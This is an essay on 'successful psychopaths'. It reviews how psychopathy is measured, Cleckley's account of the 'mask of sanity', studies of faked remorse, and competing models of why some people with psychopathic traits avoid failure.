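# Successful psychopaths and the problem of detecting callousness behind good behavior

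## What psychopathy is and how it is measured

Psychopathy is a personality pattern of callousness, manipulation and shallow emotion, and most definitions also include impulsive or antisocial conduct. Callousness here means a lack of concern for other people's suffering or welfare. Psychologists learned most of what they know about psychopathy from prisoners, whose records leave little doubt that they have harmed someone. But some people with strong psychopathic traits avoid conviction or rise to good positions. Researchers call them successful psychopaths, though they disagree about which of the two counts as success. These people pose a practical problem for employers, parole boards and anyone choosing a partner, who have to judge whether a likable, well-behaved person cares about others or has only found that good behavior is useful.

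The modern description of psychopathy comes from the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who in 1941 described people who seem likeable but have deep deficits in remorse, empathy and attachment. People often confuse psychopathy with psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality. Berg, Smith and colleagues (2013) reviewed the evidence in *Misconceptions regarding psychopathic personality* and found the link between the two negligible or even negative. Psychopathic people typically reason about abstract moral problems as well as anyone else, and in some studies better. So a person's ability to explain why cruelty is wrong is poor evidence that cruelty bothers them.

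Antisocial personality disorder is closer to psychopathy, but this psychiatric diagnosis is based mainly on conduct, such as a long history of lying, stealing, and breaking rules and laws. Psychopathy is defined more by personality. In prisons, antisocial personality disorder is two to three times as common as psychopathy, so most prisoners who qualify for the diagnosis are not psychopathic. Some people with psychopathic traits also do not meet the criteria for antisocial personality disorder. Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson (2026), in *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem*, call them "a small minority", and this is roughly the group in which one would expect to find successful psychopaths. Neither of the main diagnostic manuals, the DSM-5 and the ICD-11, lists psychopathy as a separate disorder, according to *Associations between triarchic traits and mental health symptoms*.

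Everyday selfishness is harder to distinguish from psychopathy because the two lie on a continuum. A colleague who takes credit for shared work may still feel bad on learning that it hurt someone, and may be devoted to his children. In psychopathy, guilt and attachment are also weak, and the disregard for others appears in most parts of the person's life. Researchers therefore look for many pronounced traits occurring together.

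### The Psychopathy Checklist

Most researchers treat the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, as the standard instrument. The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed it with prisoners. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the files and scores 20 items: 0 if the item does not apply, 1 if it applies in part, 2 if it clearly applies. Totals run from 0 to 40. Eighteen of the items fall into four groups, which *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* sets out as follows:

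- Interpersonal: superficial charm, a grandiose sense of self-worth, pathological lying, manipulation.
- Affective: lack of remorse, shallow emotion, lack of empathy, failure to accept responsibility for one's actions.
- Lifestyle: a constant need for stimulation, living off other people, no realistic long-term goals, impulsivity, irresponsibility.
- Antisocial: poor control of one's behavior, early behavior problems, juvenile delinquency, breaking the terms of a conditional release, and a record of many different kinds of crime.

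The two items left over concern promiscuity and a string of short marriages.

The files matter as much as the interview. A rater who has them does not have to rely on a practiced liar's word, and researchers sometimes score the checklist from files alone. *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* gives the usual cutoffs as 30 with an interview and about 25 without one, because ratings from files tend to be a little low for high scorers. Some European researchers prefer 25 with or without an interview. In the cohort of young violent offenders whose items appear above, 15.2% reached 25 but only 4.2% reached 30.

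The PCL-R cutoff of 30 identifies people who are callous and whose lives have also gone visibly wrong. The interpersonal and affective groups contain eight items, worth at most 16 points. A callous, manipulative person who scores all 16 but plans ahead, holds down a job and has never been in trouble would total only slightly more. Someone with no points in the antisocial group would need full marks on all fifteen other items to reach 30. Raters may leave out an item that cannot apply and scale up the total, which makes 30 slightly easier to reach.

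### Questionnaires and the triarchic model

Outside prisons, psychologists seldom have a file to read or time for a long interview, so they wrote questionnaires in which people describe themselves. These depend on truthful answers from people who may lie easily.

The Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale, or LSRP, follows Hare's approach. One part measures a callous, manipulative outlook and the other measures impulsive living. The Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised, or PPI-R, draws on a wider range of theories and has eight subscales. Three of them (social influence, fearlessness and immunity to stress) combine into a factor called fearless dominance. Four more, including blaming others and a self-serving, scheming attitude to people, combine into self-centered impulsivity. The eighth, coldheartedness, belongs to neither factor. In *An Examination of the Psychopathic Personality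 Inventory's Nomological Network*, Miller and Lynam (2011) regret that studies often drop it for that reason. The omission is odd because coldheartedness is the subscale closest to what an employer or a partner would want to know.

Christopher Patrick, Don Fowles and Robert Krueger proposed the triarchic model in 2009 to organize these competing lists. They described psychopathy as a mixture of three components. Boldness is fearless assurance, which includes calm under threat, social dominance and quick recovery from setbacks. Meanness is callous exploitation of other people. Disinhibition is poor impulse control. The Triarchic Psychopathy Measure (TriPM), a 58-item questionnaire, has a subscale for each. Even people who reject the model as a definition of psychopathy can use it to see how much the older instruments differ in content.

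Researchers usually express those differences as correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two measurements go together. At 0, a person's place on one scale doesn't help predict their place on the other, and at 1 it predicts it exactly. A negative correlation means that people who score high on one scale tend to score low on the other. If the correlation is .5, about two thirds of the people in the top half on one scale will also be in the top half on the other. If it is .16, about 55% will be, which is only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

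In *The Role of Fearless Dominance in Psychopathy*, Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues (2012) collected correlations between TriPM boldness and other psychopathy measures. Boldness correlates .74 with fearless dominance on the PPI and −.01 with the LSRP. Two researchers studying "psychopathy" in a group of students, one using the PPI and the other the LSRP, may therefore be describing rather different people.

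### Do crime and boldness belong in the definition?

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether crime belongs in the definition of psychopathy. Hare's tradition counts persistent antisocial behavior as part of the syndrome. Miller and Lynam defend a measure of this kind, arguing that people study psychopathy because of its links to crime, violence and reoffending. The triarchic model and the theory behind the PPI-R leave criminal acts out of the definition and treat them as a possible result of the personality. I find the case for leaving them out stronger when the purpose is detection.

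A scale that counts past violence will predict future violence for that reason alone, and Berg, Smith and colleagues conclude that this seems to be why the scales predict physical aggression. Convictions also depend on money, lawyers and luck, which have nothing to do with whether a person cares about anyone.

The dispute over boldness is newer and sharper. Berg, Lilienfeld and Sellbom (2017), in *The Role of Boldness in Psychopathy*, describe one camp that considers boldness necessary but not sufficient for psychopathy, and another that considers it largely or entirely irrelevant. Miller and Lynam made the case against boldness by pooling 61 samples of people who had taken the PPI. Self-centered impulsivity correlated .51 with total scores on other psychopathy measures, while fearless dominance correlated only .16. Fearless dominance was associated with extraversion (.50) and with less anxiety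 and low mood, but it was almost unrelated to aggression (−.04) or symptoms of antisocial personality disorder (.07). Miller and Lynam thought this pattern looked like good adjustment.

Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues replied that a disorder can have attractive parts. Hypomania, a milder form of mania, often makes people feel confident and energetic, and its definition includes those features. They added that clinicians since Cleckley have described psychopathic patients as poised and free of worry, and that Miller and Lynam had overlooked a questionnaire by Hare whose interpersonal and affective part correlates .53 with fearless dominance. They also cited a study that sorted psychopathic prisoners into an emotionally stable group and an aggressive, distressed one. The average member of the stable group scored higher on fearless dominance than about four fifths of the other group. Some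 gap was bound to appear, though, because the study estimated fearless dominance from the same personality questionnaire it had used to sort the prisoners. A second study found a smaller gap, which also appeared on a subscale for social influence.

This is partly a disagreement about a word, as Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues half concede. They also agree with their critics that a person who is bold and nothing else is not a psychopath, which is the point that matters most for detection. On their account, boldness becomes psychopathy only when combined with meanness, disinhibition or both. Later evidence fits this account. In the meta-analysis *The Relation Between Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression*, psychopathy measures were less strongly linked to sexual aggression the more boldness they contained, and more strongly linked the more meanness or disinhibition they contained. Fearless dominance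 is also almost unrelated to empathy (−.09 in Miller and Lynam's data), so a confident, unruffled manner is very little evidence either way about whether someone cares about others.

Whether a successful psychopath can exist depends on how psychopathy is defined. If the definition includes persistent crime, the phrase is nearly a contradiction, and the best candidate is an offender who hasn't been caught. If psychopathy is meanness plus disinhibition, successful cases are possible but surprising, and their success probably has another cause, perhaps intelligence or a wealthy family. If the definition also includes boldness, psychopathy itself may provide some of the poise that gets people hired. But studies of "successful psychopathy" that rely on fearless dominance may fill their samples with people who are successful, bold and kind.

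### How many people, and how sure can a test be?

Psychopathic traits vary by degree. Early findings suggested that psychopaths might form a separate category, but later studies using the PCL-R and the PPI-R have generally not replicated them. Any cutoff is therefore a convention, like the threshold for high blood pressure, and changing it changes how many people count as psychopaths.

Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, pooled 16 samples with 11,497 adults and estimated a prevalence of 4.5%. Individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%. Studies that used the PCL-R or its shorter versions averaged 1.2%, and studies that used other instruments averaged 5.4%. Prevalence also varied by the kind of people sampled, from 1.9% in community samples to 8.1% among students and 12.9% among employees of certain organizations. The last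 figure comes from only three studies with a total of 668 people, and each used a different instrument and cutoff. One of them counted anyone who scored at least one and a half standard deviations above the average on the PPI-R. If scores follow a bell curve, that cutoff classifies about 7% of the comparison population as psychopathic, regardless of how callous that population is.

Stricter definitions give a much lower figure. In *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) applied six definitions drawn from the rival models to 682 people's answers to a general personality questionnaire. Most of these definitions required a person to score far from the average on three quarters of the relevant traits. About 0.55% qualified, or roughly four people. Relaxing the requirement to 60% of the traits tripled the figure to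 1.65%. Chinchilla and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.7% for Great Britain. Around 1% is a fair working figure for psychopathy in the strict sense, with many more people somewhat below the threshold.

The base rate of psychopathy is the proportion of a population that is psychopathic. If 12 people in a company of 1,000 are psychopathic, the base rate is 1.2%. A test's sensitivity is the share of psychopathic people it flags, so a test that flags 8 of every 10 has a sensitivity of 80%. Its specificity is the share of everyone else it clears, so a test that clears 90 of every 100 people who are not psychopathic has a specificity of 90%.

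If the company gave this invented test to all 1,000 employees, it would flag about 10 of the 12 psychopathic people and about 99 of the other 988, so only one in eleven flagged employees would be psychopathic. If 1,000 male prisoners took the same test, and 15.7% of them were psychopathic, the rate Hare found among North American inmates, it would flag about 126 psychopathic prisoners and 84 others. Six in ten flagged prisoners would then be psychopathic.

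## Deciding what the outward normality hides

A test can correctly flag someone without showing what lies behind his good manners. He may be hiding a plan, or he may be hiding nothing and simply lack a feeling that everyone assumes he has. An employer or a parole board would need different evidence for each case.

The idea of a hidden condition comes from Cleckley's *The Mask of Sanity*, which he first published in 1941 and was still revising in 1976. His account of what the mask covers differs a good deal from the popular one.

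### Cleckley's patients

Cleckley worked at a state hospital in Georgia, where about an eighth of his patients fit no existing diagnosis, according to The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the “Psychopath”*. These patients talked pleasantly, passed mental examinations easily and saw nothing wrong with themselves, but their records showed that they could not lead normal lives. Psychiatrists of the time used the word "psychopathic" for conditions ranging from addiction to mood disorders, but Cleckley wanted to reserve it for this group.

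Cleckley gave 16 criteria. Four describe the mask: charm and good intelligence, no delusions, no nervousness, and suicide rarely carried out. Six concern conduct, including unreliability, failure to learn from experience and antisocial acts without an adequate motive. The other six concern feeling and honesty, including untruthfulness, lack of remorse and an incapacity for love. The mask is therefore an appearance of mental health more than of kindness. Cleckley thought these patients often seemed saner than average, but the way they lived contradicted that impression.

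One of them was Max, a military veteran and boxer. While confined to the hospital, he announced that he was an artist and gave the staff religious figures he had sculpted from chewed bread. He then asked for leave to buy paints, a private room to use as a studio, and finally parole, and the staff granted all three. Soon after his release he got into a bar fight and beat his wife. If he had plotted his way out of the hospital, he would have had every reason to behave for a few months. Another patient's mother told Cleckley that her daughter did mean to stop doing terrible things, but that "she doesn't mean it enough to matter."

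Cleckley found this self-defeating streak throughout the group. His patients stole and forged for tiny sums at great risk, and they abandoned whatever was going well for them, including crime. He thought this distinguished them from ordinary criminals, who usually have a goal and sometimes achieve it. He also insisted that psychiatrists could not see the disorder by observing patients on the ward. They had to follow them "into the marketplace, the saloon, and the brothel," and into their homes and jobs.

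Cleckley described a few psychopaths who kept up their careers, including a businessman, a scientist, a physician and a psychiatrist. He called them incomplete manifestations of the disorder. He thought they had the same inner defect as his other cases, but it had not yet ruined their work and social life. They were early examples of what are now called successful psychopaths.

Researchers who disagree about boldness or anxiety often appeal to what Cleckley meant. In *Cleckley's psychopaths*, Crego and Widiger (2016) made the first systematic ratings of his 15 detailed case histories. They scored each case on Cleckley's own 16 criteria, on 33 further traits from newer models (including boldness, fearlessness, cruelty and aggression), and on 30 traits of general personality. Rating the cases settles arguments about Cleckley better than quoting him does, because an author's list of criteria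 can differ from the people he had in mind. Most of the 15 were plainly free of anxiety, and all had broken the law in some way, but only a few were notably hostile or aggressive. The ratings are limited by the histories, however, because Cleckley chose the patients to illustrate his idea and decided which of their actions to write down.

### What Cleckley thought was missing

Cleckley thought these patients do not grasp the emotional meaning of experience. He compared the condition to aphasia, a language disorder in which some patients speak fluently but make no sense. A psychopathic man uses words like "love" and "shame" correctly, with the right tone and facial expression, but they mean nothing to him emotionally and so do not influence his behavior. Cleckley wrote that the observer comes to suspect "a subtly constructed reflex machine which can mimic the human personality perfectly."

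Cleckley did not think the patient puts on the mask deliberately. Someone who has never felt deep grief or love has nothing to compare his reactions with. He hears other people say they are sorry, says it himself, and has no reason to suspect that they mean something more by it. As Cleckley put it, "he does not differ from other men as he sees them." This is why the criteria include loss of insight.

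Untruthfulness is also on the list, but a patient who lies about some things may be sincere about others. If he took money and denies it, he knows he is lying, but when he says he loves his wife, he may be sincerely describing the only thing he has ever known as love.

### Three things a mask could be

Later writers have used the word "mask" for at least three different conditions, and they lead to different expectations about behavior.

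The schemer knows that he does not care about others and that they would shun him if they found out. He acts warmly to get something. Most films about psychopaths portray this type, and Hare's phrase "social predators" also suggests it.

Cleckley's own view is that the imitator lacks a response other people have, copies its outward signs from watching them, and may not know that anything is missing.

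The third possibility is dormant concern. The person can be moved by someone else's distress, but seldom is unless something draws his attention to it. The rest of the time he pursues what he wants and hardly thinks about the people he hurts.

| | Nobody is watching | Incentives change | Someone asks him directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemer | He drops the act once he feels sure that nobody will find out. | He behaves well for exactly as long as it pays. | He says he cares, and knows that he is lying. |
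| Imitator | He follows the impulse of the moment and takes little trouble to hide it. | A reward improves his display of concern but doesn't supply the feeling. | He says he cares, and believes it. |
| Dormant concern | He may help a person crying in front of him and cheat one he never sees. | A reason to attend to others brings out real concern, which fades when the reason goes. | He says he cares, and at that moment he does. |

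All three men give the same answer to a direct question, so the answer does very little to distinguish them. A skilled interviewer might still catch the schemer in a contradiction, because he is hiding something he knows, but the imitator has no secret to uncover. The question itself temporarily changes the man with dormant concern, so his sincerity reflects how he feels during the interview but is a poor guide to how he will behave a month later.

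Secret observation works best on the schemer, provided he doesn't suspect it. It does not distinguish the imitator from the man with dormant concern, since either might walk past somebody in trouble. Telling them apart would require directing their attention to another person's pain and measuring a response they cannot easily fake. Researchers have tried this by instructing psychopathic offenders to empathize while scanning their brains.

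Cleckley's cases are evidence against scheming as a general explanation of outward normality. Max schemed well enough to get his studio, but he seems to have had no plan for the week after his release. The mother's remark about her daughter sounds more like dormant concern than Cleckley's own theory, because it implies that her daughter's intention was real but too weak. But Cleckley met his patients in a psychiatric hospital, and a competent schemer has a good chance of never being in one, so we can learn little from his cases about how many schemers there are outside.

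### Can psychopathic people fake feeling?

Both the schemer and the imitator must be able to fake emotions. In *The Mask of Sanity Revisited*, Book, Methot and colleagues (2015) ran three studies to test whether people with stronger psychopathic traits are better at this. They drew partly on Robert Frank, who argued that emotions such as remorse reassure others that a person will deal honestly, so a cheat gains by faking them.

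In the first study, 31 male prisoners, 50 men from the surrounding community and 40 male students copied the expression in a photograph of a frightened face. The researchers scored each attempt for features such as wide eyes and raised eyebrows, and other students rated how genuine the fear looked. Men who scored higher on the callous, manipulative part of the LSRP questionnaire did better on both measures, with correlations between .31 and .38. Among the prisoners, total PCL-R scores correlated .31 with getting the features right but only .02 with looking genuine. Copying a photograph that stays in view is much easier than showing fear at the right moment in a conversation.

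The second study was closer to real life. Forty-five male students each described, on video, something they had done that should have made them feel remorse but had not. Book and colleagues asked them to fake remorse and promised lottery tickets for a convincing performance. A separate group of 72 students then rated the videos without knowing the remorse was false. Total scores on a short form of the PPI were unrelated to how genuine the speakers seemed (−.01). The fearless dominance factor was weakly related (.14), and this correlation rose to .42 only after the researchers statistically controlled for self-centered impulsivity.

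Book and colleagues treat this as evidence about the interpersonal and affective side of psychopathy. But fearless dominance measures boldness, which is almost unrelated to empathy. The safer conclusion is that bold students fake remorse convincingly if they are not also impulsive. Scores on that factor cannot show whether callous students do so too.

The third study did use PCL-R scores, which cover callousness directly. Seventy students rated short videos of four violent offenders from a maximum-security prison, who were also feigning remorse. The two men with high interpersonal and affective scores seemed clearly more genuine. The more convincing of them was rated 2.4 points higher on a 7-point scale than the man with low scores on both halves of the checklist. But there was only one man for each combination of scores, so the ratings can show that these particular men were persuasive,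 but not that their psychopathic traits made them so. One of them might have been a natural storyteller. The results for impulsivity also conflict, since it made the students less convincing, while the most convincing prisoner scored high on both halves.

None of the speakers in these videos felt real remorse, so the experiments do not show how often an observer would mistake a false apology for a true one. The performances also did not fool people especially well. The average ratings in both remorse studies were slightly below the midpoint of the scale (5.14 on a scale from 1 to 10 and 3.75 on a scale from 1 to 7), although Book and colleagues say they were above it.

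The evidence for skillful mimicry is therefore suggestive but fairly thin. It also concerns only what people can do on request, which leaves open whether they do it in daily life and whether they know they are doing it. An older experiment that Book and colleagues cite bears more directly on those questions. In 1993 Christopher Patrick's team showed offenders unpleasant pictures without telling them to pretend. The psychopathic offenders had abnormal bodily reactions but moved their brow muscles as much as anyone else. This mismatch between face and body is roughly what Cleckley's theory of unwitting imitation would predict.

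An imitator also has to recognize the emotions he copies. The evidence on this point is better, since a meta-analysis that Book and colleagues describe found only a very small deficit in this ability (a correlation below .10). They use "callous empathy" to mean reading other people's feelings accurately and using the knowledge for one's own ends.

### Has Cleckley only invented a monster?

The journalist Janet Malcolm thought Cleckley's idea of the psychopath was an evasion. Her book *The Journalist and the Murderer* is about the writer Joe McGinniss, who had used Cleckley's work to make sense of Jeffrey MacDonald, a murderer who did not seem like one. Robin quotes her argument at length in *Janet Malcolm on the moral evasion of psychological language*. Malcolm compared Cleckley's psychopath to Count Dracula and Frankenstein's monster, and saw them all as ways to keep believing that human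 beings are naturally good, because whoever does evil turns out not to be a real human being. She also found the mask trivial, since everyone tries to hide bad behavior and "every villain wears a mask of goodness." In her view, calling a murderer a psychopath only restates the mystery.

She has a point about the language. "Reflex machine" is Cleckley's own phrase, and he wrote in the same passage that the psychopath is not "a complete man at all." The image of the psychopath as a monster also grew after Cleckley. *The Great American Disorder* (Heilskov, 2026) traces the psychopath's place in popular culture back to his criteria. Hare gave the serial killer Ted Bundy a score of 39 out of 40 after Bundy's execution. Rasmus Larsen, discussing his book *Psychopathy Unmasked* in Rorotoko (2025), grants that figures like Hannibal Lecter are caricatures, but he thinks they are not completely remote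 from how clinicians and courts use the term.

Malcolm is also right that the label cannot explain a crime when that crime is the only evidence for it. If people call a man a psychopath only because he killed, calling him one does not explain why he killed.

The patients in *The Mask of Sanity* don't fit a horror story. They seldom killed anyone, often did harm without malice, and ruined themselves along with everybody else. The New Republic describes Cleckley as fond of some of them, and he wanted medicine to treat them. His claim also goes beyond the trivial one that bad people hide what they do. An ordinary villain hides his conduct to keep what he gains from it, whereas Cleckley's patients repeatedly won people's trust and then wasted it for almost nothing. That pattern may or may not amount to one disorder, but a reader could not have predicted it just from knowing that villains hide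 their conduct. A description can also be useful before anyone knows the cause, and because psychopathic traits vary by degree, using the word "psychopath" does not imply a separate kind of human being.

Another objection is harder to answer. If rudeness shows that a man is callous, and charm shows that he is callous and hiding it, then nothing he does could count in his favor. Cleckley is open to this objection when he says that he slowly became convinced about a patient from "multitudinous small impressions," which a second psychiatrist has no way to check.

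The mask Cleckley described was convincing in conversation but failed in ordinary life, and anyone could look up the failures in the records. More generally, a suspicion about someone becomes testable once the person who holds it specifies the kind of mask. If a colleague is a schemer, he should behave worse when he is sure that nobody will find out, so the suspicion should weaken if he passes up several such chances. Charm should hardly count as evidence, because a sign is evidence of callousness only if callous people show it more often than others do, and plenty of kind people are charming.

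Suppose a man treats people well in every situation anyone can arrange, whether or not he is watched and whether he gains or loses by it. He might still behave differently in some situation that has never come up, but that is true of everyone, so it is no reason to suspect him in particular.

The objection is strongest when applied to successful people. Cleckley's evidence for a hidden defect was how badly his patients' lives had gone. The lives of his businessman and his physician had gone much less badly, so he had to rely more on his own sense of their inner reactions. Anyone who calls a successful person psychopathic has the same difficulty, and needs evidence of callousness that does not depend on the person having failed.

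## Explaining why some psychopathic people avoid failure

To explain how some psychopathic people succeed, researchers first have to define success. In *Social status as one key indicator of successful psychopathy*, Persson and Lilienfeld (2019) found six definitions in use. Five require strong psychopathic traits and one other condition: having no convictions, being out of prison, having high social status, refraining from serious antisocial behavior, or being highly intelligent. The sixth covers serial killers who escaped detection for a long time.

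The definition of success determines whom researchers study. A drug dealer the police never caught qualifies if success means having no convictions, but probably not if it means social status. A surgeon with one conviction for drunk driving qualifies only if success means social status.

Persson and Lilienfeld criticize each definition of success. If success means being out of prison, a man becomes a successful psychopath on the day of his release without having changed. Convictions also depend partly on the country, the type of crime, and age, since a 60-year-old who has offended at the same rate as a 20-year-old has avoided capture for much longer. Intelligence is mostly unrelated to psychopathy, and although it may help some psychopathic people, it probably isn't enough to make anyone successful. Persson and Lilienfeld settle on strong psychopathic traits together with high status, little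 aggressive behavior, or both, and treat success as a matter of degree. Their definition is an improvement, but it still puts a violent executive in the same category as an unemployed man who has never hit anyone.

Some researchers reject the idea of a successful psychopath. Smith, Watts and Lilienfeld (2014), in *On the trail of the elusive successful psychopath*, quote two critics who call it an "oxymoron" because a personality disorder, by definition, impairs several areas of a person's life. Smith and colleagues reply that some people with bipolar disorder do remarkable creative work. Besides, the critics' definition rules out only psychopaths who succeed at everything. A man can wreck two marriages and lose all his friends while his career goes well.

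### Looking for psychopathic people outside prison

In 1977 the psychologist Cathy Widom, then at Harvard, tried to recruit psychopathic people who were living freely in Boston. She advertised in newspapers, at first for people who would "do almost anything for a dare," and later for "charming, aggressive, carefree people" who were irresponsible but good at "looking after number one."

Gao and Raine (2010), in *Successful and Unsuccessful Psychopaths*, describe the 28 men in Widom's final sample. Most came from the lower social classes. Sixty-four percent had an adult arrest record, but only 18% had a conviction, and nearly half had received outpatient psychiatric care. A few of Widom's recruits had good jobs, such as investment banking, but Smith and colleagues regard the sample as mostly troublemakers who had largely escaped the law.

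Widom's advertisement helps explain this, because she asked for impulsive people, and a cautious manipulator with a career to protect had little reason to reply. In 1994, other researchers reused her advertisements, and 93% of the people they recruited had already been incarcerated.

Another early study, from 1983, used a personality test to identify eight medical students as "adaptive sociopaths" and matched them with eight other students. Seven of the adaptive sociopaths admitted to an arrest, compared with two of the controls, but the groups did not differ in empathy. The test is poor at measuring the callous side of psychopathy, so these students may have been reckless but not callous.

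Most later studies used college students because they are easy to recruit. Students can expect better careers than most people, but Gao and Raine point out that researchers had almost never checked whether the psychopathic ones had criminal records, and no study had shown that they did better at work than their classmates. Raine's group recruited from temporary employment agencies and checked official records, so the best-documented successful psychopaths of that period were temporary workers with no convictions.

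### Four explanations

In *Successful Psychopathy*, Lilienfeld, Watts and Smith (2015) compared competing models of how psychopathic people might succeed, and noted that there was still little rigorous evidence that psychopathic traits bring success. The first three explanations below come from that work. Emily Lasko and David Chester later tested the fourth, the compensatory model.

| Model | How the successful person differs | What studies should find | How callous he is |
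|---|---|---|---|
| Differential severity | He has the usual traits in a milder form. | People with moderate scores do better than people with very high scores. | Less callous than a typical psychopathic prisoner. |
| Moderated expression | He has the same traits, but intelligence, upbringing or self-control holds them in check. | Psychopathic traits are less strongly linked to crime in people who have the protective quality. | Possibly just as callous. |
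| Differential configuration | He has a different mix of traits, such as more boldness and less disinhibition. | Some components of psychopathy go with success and others with failure. | It depends on how much meanness is in the mix. |
| Compensatory | He has developed unusually good self-control over the years. | Self-control grows fastest in the psychopathic people who stop offending. | Possibly just as callous, but better behaved than he used to be. |

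An employer would care about the last column. If differential severity is right, a good career is mildly reassuring about someone's character, but if moderated expression or the compensatory model is right, it may only mean that the person has learned self-restraint.

The models are hard to tell apart because they overlap. Self-control can count as something separate from psychopathy that restrains it, or, when called low disinhibition, as part of a person's mix of traits. Finding that successful psychopaths have good self-control therefore supports three of the four models.

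Gao and Raine proposed a biological version of moderated expression. In their view, both successful and unsuccessful psychopaths lack emotional empathy, but successful ones have normal or superior brain function, which lets them plan, notice danger and harm people by manipulation or fraud instead of violence. They call the model very preliminary. The studies of students and of people who answered advertisements mostly found the same deficits as in prisoners, but those of temporary workers mostly did not.

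### Stress, self-discipline and growing up

The best-known of the studies of temporary workers is *Autonomic stress reactivity and executive functions in successful and unsuccessful criminal psychopaths*, by Ishikawa and colleagues (2001). They compared 13 psychopathic people without convictions, 16 with at least one, and 26 controls. They measured each person's heart rate under emotional stress and gave a card-sorting test, in which people have to work out a rule from feedback and notice when it changes.

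The convicted group's hearts reacted less to stress than the controls'. The unconvicted group's hearts reacted more than either other group's, and that group also did better at sorting cards. Gao and Raine suggest that this kind of bodily reaction warns people when they are about to get caught, and that flexible thinking helps them act on the warning. On that account, the unconvicted group had avoided punishment but not necessarily hurting people, and the study's title describes both groups as criminal.

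These results fit moderated expression, but they count against two protective factors people usually suggest. The groups did not differ in IQ, so intelligence does not explain who escaped conviction. A stable home does not explain it either, because the unconvicted group had more parental absence in childhood than the others.

But thirteen people is a very small group, and two or three unusual members could have produced the result. Zijlmans, Marhe and colleagues (2021), in *No Association Between Autonomic Functioning and Psychopathy and Aggression*, measured heart and skin responses in 112 young men with multiple problems and found no link with psychopathy. This is a reason for caution, though not a failed replication, because they were asking a different question.

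For *The search for the successful psychopath* (2010), Stephanie Mullins-Sweatt and colleagues sent psychologists and lawyers Hare's description of a psychopath and asked whether they had ever known someone who matched it and was also successful. Jarrett (2010) reports in *Hunting the successful psychopath* that 147 of the 207 people who replied said they had known one. People with nobody in mind were probably less likely to reply, so this result does not mean that most professionals know a successful psychopath.

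The respondents then rated the personality of the person they had in mind. The ratings matched the standard picture of a psychopath except on conscientiousness, the tendency to be organized, careful and hard-working. Ordinary psychopaths score low on this trait, but the respondents rated these people high on self-discipline and striving for achievement.

But Mullins-Sweatt and colleagues had asked respondents to describe successful people, and anyone describing a successful colleague is likely to call him disciplined. Respondents could also describe only people whose callousness they had already noticed, or thought they had, so the study missed those who hid it best, which limits its use for understanding detection.

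Lasko and Chester avoided that problem by following the same people over time. Young (2020) reports in *“Successful” psychopaths learn to control their antisocial impulses* that they used seven years of data on 1,354 American adolescents who had all committed a serious offense. Every six months, the adolescents answered questions about psychopathic traits, impulse control, control of aggression and any new offenses. Those who began with more grandiose and manipulative traits gained both kinds of self-control faster. This pattern was notably stronger among those who did not reoffend, as the compensatory model predicts. It held when Lasko and Chester changed how many new offenses counted as failure, and when they measured success by school enrollment.

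"Success" here only meant that a teenager who had committed a serious crime reported no new ones, or was still enrolled in school. The explanation also overlaps with the outcome it explains, because a young man who learns to control his aggression will naturally commit fewer assaults. Grandiosity and manipulation were the traits that predicted growing self-control, so the result may not apply to callousness.

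The adolescents may also have become less psychopathic. *Maturation as a Promoter of Change in Features of Psychopathy* cites an analysis of the same long-running project in which more than two thirds of the boys showed a relative decrease in psychopathic features. Those boys' scores fell by an average of 29 points on a questionnaire scored from 50 to 200. Some of the "successful" adolescents may therefore have had less to restrain. These results don't show that their callousness stayed the same while their self-control improved, as the compensatory model requires.

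A smaller study suggests otherwise. *Influence of psychopathic traits on desistance factors from criminal behavior* followed 165 adolescent offenders for ten years. Their psychopathic traits declined but remained strongly linked to delinquency. If growing self-control compensates for psychopathy, that link should have been weaker among those who matured most. But neither maturity nor events such as getting a job or becoming a parent changed the link.

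### Which traits go with success

Sellbom, Anderson and colleagues (2022) tested two of the models together in *Evaluation of the Moderated-Expression and Differential Configuration Hypotheses*. They defined success as less crime. They recruited 212 adults from the community, deliberately including many with psychopathic traits, and looked for anything that strengthened or weakened the link between each trait and crime.

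Meanness was more strongly linked to crime in people who were also disinhibited, misused alcohol or drugs, or had trouble processing emotion. This supports both models, since disinhibition is a component of psychopathy and substance misuse is not. It also implies that a mean person who is sober and self-controlled is less likely to have a criminal history, so a background check will tend to miss him.

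The results for boldness are harder to interpret. A higher income seemed to protect bold people from crime, which makes sense. But bold people also seemed to be protected if they made more errors on a laboratory test of stopping themselves from pressing a button. Poor impulse control should have the opposite effect, and the study tested many possible influences, so this result may be due to chance.

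At work, too, the mix of traits seems to matter most. Vergauwe and colleagues (2021), in *Psychopathy and leadership effectiveness*, studied two samples of leaders, each paired with a subordinate (178 and 668 pairs). The leaders filled in psychopathy questionnaires, and the subordinates rated the leaders' performance and charisma. If mild psychopathy is best, the ratings should rise with psychopathy up to a point and then fall. If another quality keeps psychopathy in check, the effect of psychopathy should depend on that quality. The study found little sign of either pattern. In both samples, however, different components of psychopathy had different effects, as the differential-configuration model predicts.

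Everyone in these samples had already become a leader. If very psychopathic people tend to fail before anyone promotes them, a study of leaders would miss them, and mild traits would look less advantageous than they are. The subordinates judged how well the leader did the job, not whether he cared about them.

Persson and Lilienfeld's own data suggest which traits go with social status. They gave 591 American adults the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure and asked about their education, their household income and where they would place themselves on a social ladder. Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *The Development and Validation of the Successful Psychopathy Scale*, collected similar data from 230 people. The two sets of correlations with status are very close:

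| | Persson and Lilienfeld | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Boldness | .20 | .20 |
| Meanness | −.04 | .06 |
| Disinhibition | −.18 | −.13 |

These effects are small. The results for meanness matter most for detection because they suggest that mean people are spread almost evenly across levels of social status. Callousness does not seem to help or hurt people much on average, so high status is almost no evidence about whether someone is callous.

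Wallace and colleagues also built a questionnaire to measure successful psychopathy directly. It has 54 items, including "I am successful in life," so a high score partly reflects how successful people think they are. The total score correlated .20 with status, but the callousness subscale correlated only .08 with it.

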